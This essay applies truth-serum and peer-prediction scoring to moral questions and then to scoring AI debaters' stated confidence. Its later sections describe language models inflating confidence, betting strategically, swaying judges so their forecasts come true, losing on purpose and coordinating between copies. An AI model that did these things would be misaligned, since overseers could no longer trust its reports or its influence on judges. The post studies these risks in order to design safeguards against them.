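Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, show that a scheme must rank judges as the truth serum does if honesty is an equilibrium and honest judges' pay depends only on the probabilities they gave to the true state. Under any such scheme, a judge who gave the true state a higher probability never earns less than one who gave it a lower probability. Under some further mathematical conditions, the difference in their pay must be proportional to the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities, as in the truth serum.

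In this theorem, the "true state" is a distribution of opinion, such as 90% assent. Prelec adds that if the distribution contains enough information to establish a single objectively true answer, the scores also rank people by the probability they gave to that answer.

### A minority that was right

Suppose an organiser in the eighteenth century had asked a large panel of judges whether the slave trade was permissible. If it was permissible, 90% of them would have said so. If it was wrong, 60% would have called it permissible out of habit, while 40% would have noticed the flaws in the usual defences and called it wrong. Suppose also that the judges knew these figures and started out undecided.

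These are the numbers from the panel on factory-farmed meat with the answers swapped. The trade's defenders predict that 78% will say "permissible", and its critics predict 66%. Because the trade was wrong, only 60% say "permissible". The average prediction for "wrong" is 27%, but 40% give that answer, so the rule picks "wrong". The critics, who gave the true state a higher probability, also score higher in total, by the same 0.69 points as the dissenters on the original panel.

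For the rule to succeed here, several things have to be true:

- People must be more likely to condemn the trade if it is wrong than if it is permissible.
- The defenders must underestimate how many critics there are. If a petition had already shown everyone that 40% of people condemned the trade, neither answer would have been surprising.
- The critics must realise that they are outnumbered. If they mixed mostly with other critics and expected 70% of the panel to agree with them, the average prediction for "wrong" would be 41%, and the rule would side with the defenders.
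- The evidence must not be misleading. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the available evidence may be false, and suggest making this explicit by adding "given current evidence" to the question.

The truth about Pennsylvania's capital affects how people answer, because if it were Philadelphia, far fewer people would have learned that it was Harrisburg. The same reasoning applies to the slave trade only if its wrongness, or something closely connected with that wrongness, makes people more likely to think the trade wrong. Many people believe this, but the rule assumes it and can't test it.

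### The same reports from a different cause

The panel example doesn't specify why 90% of judges find the claim about meat compelling in one kind of population and only 60% do in the other. The judges might be responding to the moral truth, or the difference might come from how they grew up.

| | Impressions reflect moral truth | Impressions reflect upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Why 90% find the claim compelling | Buying the meat is wrong | Most judges grew up with stories about lovable farm animals |
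| Why only 60% do | Buying the meat is permissible | Fewer judges grew up with such stories |
| Assent predicted by an assenter | 78% | 78% |
| Assent predicted by a dissenter | 66% | 66% |
| Information score for "permissible" when 60% assent | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| What the highest scorers judged best | Whether buying the meat is wrong | How other judges grew up |

This leads to a simple argument against treating the scores as evidence of moral truth:

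1. The organiser calculates the scores from the judges' reports alone.
2. Any set of reports is equally likely under both explanations.
3. Any set of scores is therefore equally likely under both explanations.
4. So the scores give the organiser no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

A better formula would not help, because the argument applies to anything an organiser could calculate from the reports, including the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues argued similarly that answers and credences are not enough, but the predictions differed between their two cases, whereas here the predictions are the same too.

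The organiser could also ask the judges for their credence in the claim. A judge who knew that her impression came only from childhood stories would not treat it as evidence, so she would stay at 50%. But if the judges all believe that their impressions reflect moral truth, every judge who assents will report a credence of 60% under both explanations. The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule excludes this possibility by assuming that people know how likely each impression would be if each answer were correct.

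The argument applies to factual questions too. The reports about Philadelphia can't show whether the people who said no had learned about Harrisburg or had all seen the same misprinted map. With state capitals, though, researchers can look up all 50 answers and find out how often the rule is right. In their work on copied answers, Zhang and colleagues make the general point that an organiser who doesn't know the truth needs further assumptions to distinguish real information from a substitute that takes less effort to get.

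### Evidence from outside the reports

An organiser could have other reasons to trust the judges. Suppose the organiser has a credence of 20% that their impressions reflect moral truth and 80% that they reflect upbringing, and starts with a credence of 50% in the claim about meat. The panel then turns out to be one where 90% assent. If impressions reflect moral truth, the claim is true. If they reflect upbringing, the result has no bearing on it. The organiser's credence should therefore be

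0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

An organiser who began with 80% trust in the judges' impressions would reach 90%. But asking more judges the same question could never raise an organiser's trust from 20% to 80%, because the reports are equally likely under both explanations.

Other evidence could raise the probability that the scores track moral truth. For example, researchers might find that the judges change their minds when they learn how much chickens suffer, but not when they see the same arguments in a different order. That would make it more likely that the judges were responding to relevant reasons, but it would not prove that they gave those reasons the right weight.

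Philosophers might seem a promising panel, because examining moral arguments is part of their job. Bourget and Chalmers suggest in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that their views might provide some guidance if philosophy has any tendency to converge on the truth. An earlier survey, reported in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, collected the views of 931 philosophers from leading departments, 216 of whom also predicted the results. Those 216 expected 68% of respondents who took a side to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only about 45% did. The surprisingly popular rule would therefore select "objective", because that answer was more common than predicted.

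Prelec used this survey to illustrate the method and calculated odds of 2.56 to 1 in favour of objective aesthetic value. Dividing the actual odds by the predicted odds gives almost the same figure. By the same reasoning, the survey would support moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, because the philosophers predicted a fairly close result but about two-thirds of those who took a side were realists.

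A critic could accept these numbers but reply that philosophers had merely underestimated how fashionable realism was among their colleagues. The survey's results on religion raise a similar problem. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 21% favoured atheism, compared with 87% of other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, or religious believers may be more likely to choose that specialism.

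### Panels from different cultures

Upbringing is a less plausible explanation for agreement among judges who grew up in very different ways. Suppose the organiser recruits panels from five cultures, and 90% of each panel assents. If impressions reflect the moral truth, which is the same everywhere, the probability of this result was 1/2. If they reflect upbringing, and each culture's stories about animals developed independently, it was 1/32. The result is 16 times as likely if impressions reflect moral truth, so an organiser who thought there was a 20% chance that they do should now think there is an 80% chance.

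This does not contradict the argument about identical reports, because the organiser has added two facts the reports did not contain: which culture each judge comes from, and that those cultures developed independently. The weak point is the claim of independence. People in all five cultures might pity animals with large eyes, or see the same documentary. They might also share a bias unrelated to culture, such as a preference for their own species. Using AI models trained on similar text as the judges would be an even weaker test, however many companies built them.

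If the five panels gave very different answers, the organiser should become more confident that upbringing was responsible, unless some cultures had arguments or evidence that the others lacked. In that case, the organiser would have to decide which cultures were better informed, and could not do so from the scores alone.

### A cheaper signal

Unlike their upbringing, how hard judges think is up to them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and spelling. The glance takes no effort and gives every student the same impression. If the organiser rewards students for giving related answers, they may all do better by grading the spelling.

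The researchers prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only reports and has no prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed. Suppose students could honestly report either of two kinds of impression, and the scheme rewards one at least as much as the other. On some assignment, the impression with the higher reward could be the one about spelling. The scheme cannot detect this because it uses only the pattern of answers. Even if the rewards were equal, students would prefer to report the impression that took no effort.

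In ethics, a signal that takes little effort to observe might be whether an action is illegal, which political party condemns it, or whether it sounds disgusting. Suppose the panel judges a long list of claims about how people treat animals, and 30% of them concern species that people keep as pets. Without thinking about each claim, the judges say "wrong" if it concerns a pet species and "permissible" otherwise. Their answers would always match on the same claim and would match 58% of the time on different claims, so they would score 0.42 on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, compared with 0.045 for the honest panel.

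A moral judge might not realize that she is using a shortcut, unlike a student who grades an essay only on its spelling and knows he hasn't read it. She might sincerely mistake disgust for moral insight, so a reward for sincerity would not stop her from relying on disgust.

Gao and colleagues propose having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, grade a random selection of the essays. The organiser then rewards students for agreeing with the trusted grade and pays a flat fee for the other essays. If careful reading costs a student $5 worth of effort and earns $20 more than a glance when an essay is checked, the organiser needs to check at least a quarter of the essays. Combining these checks with the peer prediction schemes that Gao and colleagues examined would not reduce the number needed and could increase it. When everyone else is grading the spelling, a student who reads carefully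 loses peer rewards, and the rewards from the checks have to make up for that loss.

With a moral panel, the organiser would again have to decide whose moral judgment to trust. The organiser could check effort more easily, by asking judges factual questions about the arguments they were supposed to read. The answers would at least show whether the judges had read them.

### Looking past the cheap signal

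The schemes in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) rely instead on experts knowing what non-experts think. If you ask which US state is closest to Africa, most people will guess Florida. Someone who knows it is Maine probably also knows that most people say Florida, but people who say Florida may not realise there is a better answer. The schemes ask people for their own answer and for the answers that less informed people would give, and pay more for information at higher levels of expertise.

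A moral expert might likewise understand the common view and see what is wrong with it. But a vegetarian and a farmer could each describe the other's opinion accurately and regard the other as naive, so this kind of understanding doesn't show which of them is right. Knowing more about a moral doctrine doesn't make it true either, just as a theologian may know exactly what ordinary believers think, and know more than they do, and still be wrong about God.

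The organiser could also adapt the method Zhang and colleagues used against workers who copied from a language model. This would mean collecting people's instant reactions to each claim, then comparing the judges only on claims that drew the same reaction. A judge who relied on disgust would earn nothing if the instant reactions already reflected that disgust. But judges could still earn money from any other shallow signal they shared, and they would get no credit for an instant reaction that was correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that the assumptions needed to deter every form of cheating were too strong to hold in practice. Their method was better suited to simple forms, such as copying some answers and giving honest opinions on the rest.

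### A utilitarian and a Kantian

Recruiting judges from different backgrounds makes their agreement better evidence of truth but makes them less likely to share a common prior. Suppose a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, and a Kantian, who judges them by moral duty, both think it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. The utilitarian thinks the animals' suffering is obvious and is sure that 85% of the panel will call the purchase wrong. The Kantian relies on an argument she expects few people to accept, and is sure that only 55% will call it wrong. Both know that half the panel predicts 85% and the other half predicts 55%.

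| | Expected information score for "wrong" | Expected information score for "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | **+0.22** | −0.55 |
| Kantian | −0.22 | **+0.55** |

The two judges hold the same opinion about meat, but only the utilitarian expects to score higher by reporting it. This is a version of the failure that Prelec conceded can occur when people reach the same answer for different reasons.

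Judges who disagree deeply about morality can still have an incentive to be honest. That incentive requires a common prior about other people's opinions, which a utilitarian and a Kantian might share if they had read the same polls. But to rank judges by their credence in the moral truth, the organiser also needs them to agree on how opinion depends on that truth. Suppose both at first think the 90% and 60% populations are equally likely. The utilitarian thinks 90% assent would show that buying the meat is wrong, while the Kantian thinks it would show only that people had become sentimental. If they give the same answer, they will make the same predictions and earn the same scores, but draw different conclusions from the result.

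A theorem about disagreement suggests that differences in priors may be common. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same priors must have the same credence in a claim if their credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If a vegetarian and a farmer have argued about meat for years and still disagree, though each knows exactly where the other stands, they must have started with different priors or failed to reason as the theorem assumes. Taylor and Bosworth (2020) point out in *Agreeing to disagree politically* that people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and agree on the facts can still disagree about politics. Moral disagreements may be similar.

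People in a deep moral dispute may also deny that the other side's opinions are evidence. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) argues that we have no grounds for regarding people who disagree with us so fundamentally as our peers, so their disagreement alone doesn't require us to suspend judgment. It allows that we may have to be agnostic about harder questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified. A judge who accepted this argument could report honestly, be paid and still reject the panel's surprisingly popular answer because it conflicted with her deepest convictions.

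### What kind of truth could there be?

If some moral claims are objectively true, a credence of 70% that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong is much like a credence of 70% that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A good enough scheme could reward people for reporting it sincerely. To treat a high score as a sign of moral knowledge, the organiser would also need to assume that the moral truth affects what people believe. A moral realist could doubt this, for example because they think moral beliefs come mostly from upbringing and self-interest.

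Other philosophers, called expressivists, hold that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Prelec distinguishes questions whose true answer depends on the person, such as how someone would vote in a referendum, from those with the same answer for everyone. For an expressivist, asking whether buying the meat is wrong would be more like asking how someone would vote. The argument about identical reports would then be a weaker objection, because an attitude that came from childhood stories is still the judge's own. The surprisingly popular answer would be the attitude more widespread than people had realised, and a high total score would show that a judge understood other people's attitudes.

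An expressivist would also have to explain what a moral credence of 70% is. It might describe mixed feelings, or it might be the judge's forecast of the chance that she would still disapprove after hearing every argument. The organiser could partly test such a forecast by asking her again after she had heard more arguments, although she could make it come true by refusing to change her mind.

If moral claims are true or false relative to a community, upbringing may be part of what makes them true. Suppose buying the meat is wrong in a community whenever most of its members sincerely think so. Where 60% find the claim compelling, it is true for that community, and an honest majority vote would give the right answer. The surprisingly popular rule would give the wrong one, because "permissible" would be more common than people predicted. The rule might still help if the truth depended on what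 the community's deeper principles implied, since a minority could understand those principles better than the majority. Either way, the organiser would have to decide which community counted, since a cattle farmer's village, profession and country might all have different standards.

Some questions may also have no single correct answer, even within one community. Snoswell and colleagues favour asking whether an AI system's moral verdict is reasonable, which only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed did. The surprisingly popular rule can't show that two opposing answers are both reasonable. On a yes/no question, it picks the answer that is more common than predicted, and there will always be one unless the average prediction is exactly right.

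## Could these mechanisms score AI debaters' moral confidence?

Models express badly inflated confidence in debates, so an organiser might want to score AI debaters for sincerity even if the scores can't show who is right about morality. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions. Each debater gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. Since one side wins every debate, these figures should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, when neither debater had seen the other's case, and 83% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or more.

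Models that debated copies of themselves also grew more confident of winning, from 64% to 75% on average. When told that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50% and still ended at 57%. Asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to three points. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances at about 65%, so people are overconfident too.

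### Winning and being right

A debater's chance of winning depends on the judge as well as the claim. A model defending factory farming before a cattle farmer might be 90% sure it will win but only 20% sure its position is right. The judge's verdict settles whether it won, so Brier's rule can score the 90%. Scoring that forecast might correct the overconfidence Prasad and Nguyen found, but it would reward the debater for knowing its audience and wouldn't measure its credence in the claim.

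Arguing can also change the credence. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021, *Self-Persuasion*) surveyed 473 human debaters at four international competitions, where sides were drawn at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, debaters were more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side and more confident in that side's case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither an hour of debate nor a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy made a clear difference.

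Language models can shift much further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about whether to answer risky requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 25%. Some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to good arguments. An organiser who asks for a debater's credence only after the debate can't tell how much of it comes from the arguments and how much from the role.

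### A protocol for one claim

For the claim that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, the organiser could proceed as follows:

1. Thirty people consider the claim independently. Each answers "wrong" or "permissible" and predicts how the others will answer. They never see the debate.
2. The organiser privately asks each debater for its credence in the claim, its own one-word answer, and its prediction of the thirty judges' answers.
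3. The organiser tosses a coin to assign the sides. The debaters then argue before a separate judge, who can see their first credences.
4. The debaters privately restate their credences and predictions. The debate judge sees these only after giving a verdict.
5. The organiser scores both sets of reports against the thirty judges' answers.

The coin toss discourages exaggeration in the first round. A debater that claims to be 90% sure the purchase is wrong will look more convincing if it draws that side and less convincing if it draws the other. If the two effects are equal, exaggerating doesn't change its average chance of winning. By step 4 the debater knows its side and could gain by exaggerating, so the debate judge must decide before seeing the new figures.

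Keeping bets private also matters. Prasad and Nguyen compared debaters' bets with their written reasoning. When the reasoning contained a number, the bet differed from that number in 20% of cases if the opponent could see the bets and 18% if the opponent couldn't. The difference is small, but some models explicitly described their bets as strategic.

Earlier debate experiments could score confidence because the researchers knew the right answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used a proper scoring rule to reward the judge for stating an honest probability. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to state higher confidence when they were right and lower confidence when they were wrong. Combined with a more varied set of starting answers, this training beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six reasoning benchmarks. The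 moral protocol has no known answers, so its thirty judges have to serve as the standard instead.

### What each score would reward

The organiser could use the thirty judges' answers in three ways.

| Score | What the debater submits | What earns a high score | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | A one-word answer | An answer that helps predict what a randomly chosen judge said | The organiser knows the common prior |
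| Truth serum | A one-word answer and a prediction | An answer more common than the judges predicted, and an accurate prediction | The debater shares the judges' prior and treats its own impression as evidence about them |
| Later verdict | The probability that a randomly chosen judge will say "wrong" | An accurate forecast of that judge | The organiser knows the judges' error rates, to work back to a credence |

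Peer prediction and the truth serum both treat the debater as another panel member. A human judge who finds the claim compelling has some evidence about what other people think, because she is one of them. An AI debater's impression comes from its training, and might be weak evidence of what thirty people think.

Suppose the debater's own impression of the claim gives it no evidence about the judges' views. On the familiar panel, where either 90% or 60% of judges find the claim compelling, the debater would expect 75% of them to say "wrong" whether or not it found the claim compelling itself. Under the truth serum, it would expect an information score of −0.02 for "wrong" and −0.20 for "permissible", so it would answer "wrong" even if it found the claim unconvincing. Peer prediction would give it the same incentive.

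A model trained on human writing is unlikely to be such a complete outsider. But it may have learned from so many polls and arguments about meat that its own impression adds almost nothing to its forecast, and Prelec conceded that the incentive disappears in that case. The organiser could make the debater a more typical member of the panel by replacing the thirty people with AI models, but the panel would then be more likely to share the debater's mistakes.

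The later-verdict score works best for an outsider because it requires only a forecast. A debater that expects 75% of judges to say "wrong" should report 75%. But the organiser can't work out the debater's credence in the claim from that forecast without knowing the judges' error rates.

### Moving the verdict

Using the debate judge's own verdict would be cheaper than recruiting thirty more people, but the debater can influence that verdict. Suppose its credence in the claim is 60%, and it thinks a judge would endorse the claim with a probability of 90% if it is true and 50% if it is false. It expects an endorsement with probability

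0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

If the debater forecasts 74%, its expected Brier score is 0.38, where lower is better. If it can argue persuasively enough to raise the chance of an endorsement to 90%, and it forecasts 90%, its expected score improves to 0.18. Many researchers count only one of Brier's two squared distances, which halves these scores to 0.19 and 0.09.

The debater's credence is still 60%, but an organiser who worked backwards from 90% with the original error rates would conclude that the debater was certain. The debater would have scored just as well by making a rejection 90% likely, because the score rewards it for making the judge predictable in either direction.

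The first forecast creates a different conflict, because a debater that forecast a 74% chance of endorsement could then draw the opposing side and have to argue against its own forecast. Its Brier score would be 0.14 if the judge endorsed the claim and 1.10 if the judge rejected it, so it might do better by losing on purpose.

Scoring theory normally assumes that a forecast cannot affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score is generally not honest.

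For example, suppose the debate judge sees the forecast, and each extra percentage point in it raises the chance of an endorsement by a quarter of a point. If a forecast of 74% results in a 74% chance of endorsement, 74% is the honest report. But the debater would get a better expected score by saying 86%, even though that raises the chance only to 77%. Errors of this size were common in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations.

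They also show that for yes/no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the organiser likes, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. No rule can guarantee this with three or more possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes/no outcome. These rules help when the forecast itself moves the judge, but they don't stop a debater from swaying the judge with its speeches and then honestly forecasting 90%.

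Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a remedy that could also cover speeches. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If both debaters know that the judge is now 90% likely to endorse the claim, both forecast 90% and each gets zero, just as when they both forecast 74%, so neither gains from making the verdict more predictable. In a simple simulated environment, training on this relative score removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only stopped rewarding the manipulation.

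Hudson's main theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If only one debater realised how persuasive its last speech had been, it would forecast 90% while its opponent stayed at 74%, and would gain 0.05 points. The relative score also doesn't reduce a debater's incentive to win.

### How far can debaters move a judge?

The best evidence comes from factual disputes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others the participant talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

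| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after (halved scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure. After hearing a single adviser, they would have done better by giving 50% confidence to every answer, which scores 0.25. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each, but its advantage over a single adviser was statistically significant only among mainstream judges. In the published version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put that advantage at 4 to 10 percentage points.

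A lone adviser strongly influenced judges. When it argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges who had started out right stayed right. When it argued for the right answer, 75% of judges who had started out wrong changed their minds. An opponent limits this influence: mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser. A debater still has some room to make its own forecast come true, and on a moral claim nobody could tell which switches were mistakes.

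### Judges who miss the debate

Scoring debaters against judges who never hear them removes this opportunity. In the example, the chance that an unexposed judge will endorse the claim stays at 74% however well the debater argues, so the debater's best forecast is also 74%. This works only if the debater has no other way to reach the panel and the organiser collects the panel's answers before anyone publishes the debate.

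The drawback is that the organiser scores debaters against less informed people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, hearing a debate made judges seven points more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, individual human judges improved from 41% to 58%; by design, about half the judges had started with a false belief about the topic.

The debater may also change its mind during the debate. Suppose its opponent makes an argument that is new to the debater, whose credence in the claim rises from 60% to 90%. If the debater expects people who haven't heard the argument to answer as before, its best forecast is still 74%. The debater then has no scoring incentive to report what it has learned, so judges who haven't heard the argument are a better check on its credence before hearing it than after.

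In surveys, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters whether their side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, to measure confidence in the side's case separately from confidence in their own speaking. As a compromise, an organiser could similarly score the restated credences against judges who had heard other debaters argue about meat. Those judges would know the main arguments, but this debater could not have persuaded them.

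The debaters in the other rooms would need to be different models. If the same model argued in every room, a habit of persuasion it had picked up in training would reach all the judges. Running several debates on every claim would also multiply the cost.

The choice of judges also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a question in groups, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is a reason to collect the thirty judges' answers before they talk to one another.

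### Too few debaters and too many copies

Two debaters are too few to form a panel, because the share answering "wrong" can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even Witkowski and Parkes's small-group version of the truth serum needs three people, and so does the method of estimating judges' error rates from how often they agree. The thirty judges solve this problem, but a single claim still provides very little evidence about a debater's honesty.

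Suppose a debater is 60% confident in a claim but wants to appear 90% confident. It would forecast 86% instead of the honest 74%, which would worsen its Brier score by 0.029 points on average. On any single claim, exaggerating would either improve its score by 0.10 or worsen it by 0.38, depending on the verdict. An organiser with one verdict per claim would need more than 200 similar claims before the average penalty was twice its standard error. Averaging over all thirty judges on each claim would reduce the number of claims needed to about 50, if the judges' mistakes were independent.

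Adding copies of the same model would not help. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that when similar agents debated, their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. An organiser should therefore count all copies of a model as one respondent, and should not treat agreement between two copies' first credences as confirmation of either.

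Two debaters might also coordinate if each is scored separately on how well it forecasts the debate judge's verdict. They could agree in advance which of them would argue badly, and both would then forecast the verdict confidently. Copies of one model might do this without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do.

Hudson's relative score removes the shared gain, since whatever one debater gains the other loses. Scoring against unexposed people also removes it, because the debaters can't control those people's answers. If the panel consisted of AI models, the organiser would also have to keep it from communicating with the debaters.

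### Is there a credence to report?

All these scores assume that the debater has a credence in the claim. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the usual experimental techniques may not measure them correctly.

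Moral questions make this harder because models' answers to them can change with the wording, as Carro and colleagues found. A model's actions may also not match its stated views. In Geng and colleagues' debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed a quarter of its stated positions but 40% of the actions it chose in related tasks. If the organiser wants to know what a model believes about eating meat, it is unclear whether to rely on the number it states or on its actions, such as which restaurant it books.

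An organiser can at least check how stable the stated number is. The same model could answer ten versions of the question, some asking whether the purchase is permissible, each time without memory of its other answers. If its implied credences in "wrong" ranged from 55% to 65%, 60% would be a fair summary. If they ranged from 20% to 95%, the organiser should tell the debate judge that the model has no settled view and leave the claim out of the scoring. This would probably exclude many of the hardest moral questions, where a judge most needs help.

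Rewarding a model for stable answers would not show whether those answers reflected its moral confidence. The model could learn to output 60% for every version of a question because that number scored well.

### Audit or training reward?

In an audit, the organiser calculates and reports the scores but does not use them to change the model. In training, the organiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring reports more likely. Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction in both ways.

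The theorems about honesty apply less directly to an audit, because a model that gains nothing from its score has no incentive to be honest. Some useful checks don't depend on that incentive. For example, the organiser could have two copies of a model debate each other after both had stated a 60% credence that an act was wrong. If the copy that argued "wrong" finished at 75% and the copy that argued "permissible" finished at 50%, the 25-point gap would be due to their roles, since both had heard the same debate. Schwardmann and colleagues measured self-persuasion in people this way, and the method needs neither a panel nor an answer key.

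An audit can also give the debate judge a track record for each model. If unexposed judges endorsed only 70% of the claims that a model had given a 90% chance of endorsement, the debate judge would know to discount its forecasts. The record would measure how well the model predicts people's judgments, not how often its moral claims are right.

Training gives the model an incentive, but the organiser has to balance it against the reward for winning. Suppose the debate judge could see the restated credences, and a debater could raise its chance of winning by five percentage points by claiming 90% instead of 60%. If a win is worth one point, the debater gains 0.05 points from the lie and loses 0.029 in Brier score. The organiser would have to give the Brier score about 1.75 times its original weight to cancel the advantage, so it is simpler to hide the credences from the judge until after the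 verdict.

Training can also settle on answers that carry no information. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiments with the truth serum, if all 64 responses to a question give the same answer and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. The training method uses only differences between scores, so the model stops learning from that question. While the answers are converging, the increasingly common answer can earn extra points because predictions of how common it is lag behind its actual frequency. Two of their training runs collapsed in this way. They could detect the collapse because accuracy fell to about 50% on a balanced set of true/false questions. Moral claims have no answer key to check against, so the organiser might mistake a collapse for growing consensus.

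The influence problem is also worse in training. If speeches that happen to make verdicts predictable earn higher scores, training will make them more common, even if the model never plans to manipulate judges. An organiser who finds a flaw in an audit can discard the scores, but a flawed training reward will already have changed the model. An audit is therefore the safer place to start, at least until someone has tested the scores on questions with known answers.

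### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have scored AI debaters' credences in contested moral claims by any of these methods. The nearest studies each lack a part: Prasad and Nguyen asked about winning, Rahman and colleagues measured the judges' confidence, and Qiu and colleagues and Mytsyk and colleagues held no debates. Researchers could combine their methods:

1. They collect a few hundred disputed factual claims with known answers, and hide the answers from the debaters, the judges and the scoring.
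2. They train separate copies of several models under different rewards. One set is rewarded only for winning. The others also earn a truth-serum score, a score against the debate judge's verdict, a score against unexposed judges, or a score against the real answers.
3. They compare the debaters' credences with the real answers, looking separately at the claims that most of the panel got wrong.
4. They repeat the debates with moral claims for which they know what an honest report would be.

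Researchers could make the last step possible by supplying the credence themselves. They might tell a debater to assume that buying chicken from a certain farm is wrong if the birds are in pain and permissible otherwise, and that there is a 70% chance they are in pain. An honest debater would then report 70%, whichever side it had to argue. The researchers could give the judges the same principle and separate evidence about the birds. This would test sincerity about a moral conclusion without anyone having to know the moral truth.

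The claims that most of the panel got wrong would be the most revealing. If debaters scored against unexposed judges became less accurate on these claims and more accurate on the others, they would have learned to report the panel's opinion. The truth serum might do better where the panel was wrong, as the surprisingly popular rule did with state capitals, but only if the judges who knew the answer also knew that most of the panel disagreed with them.
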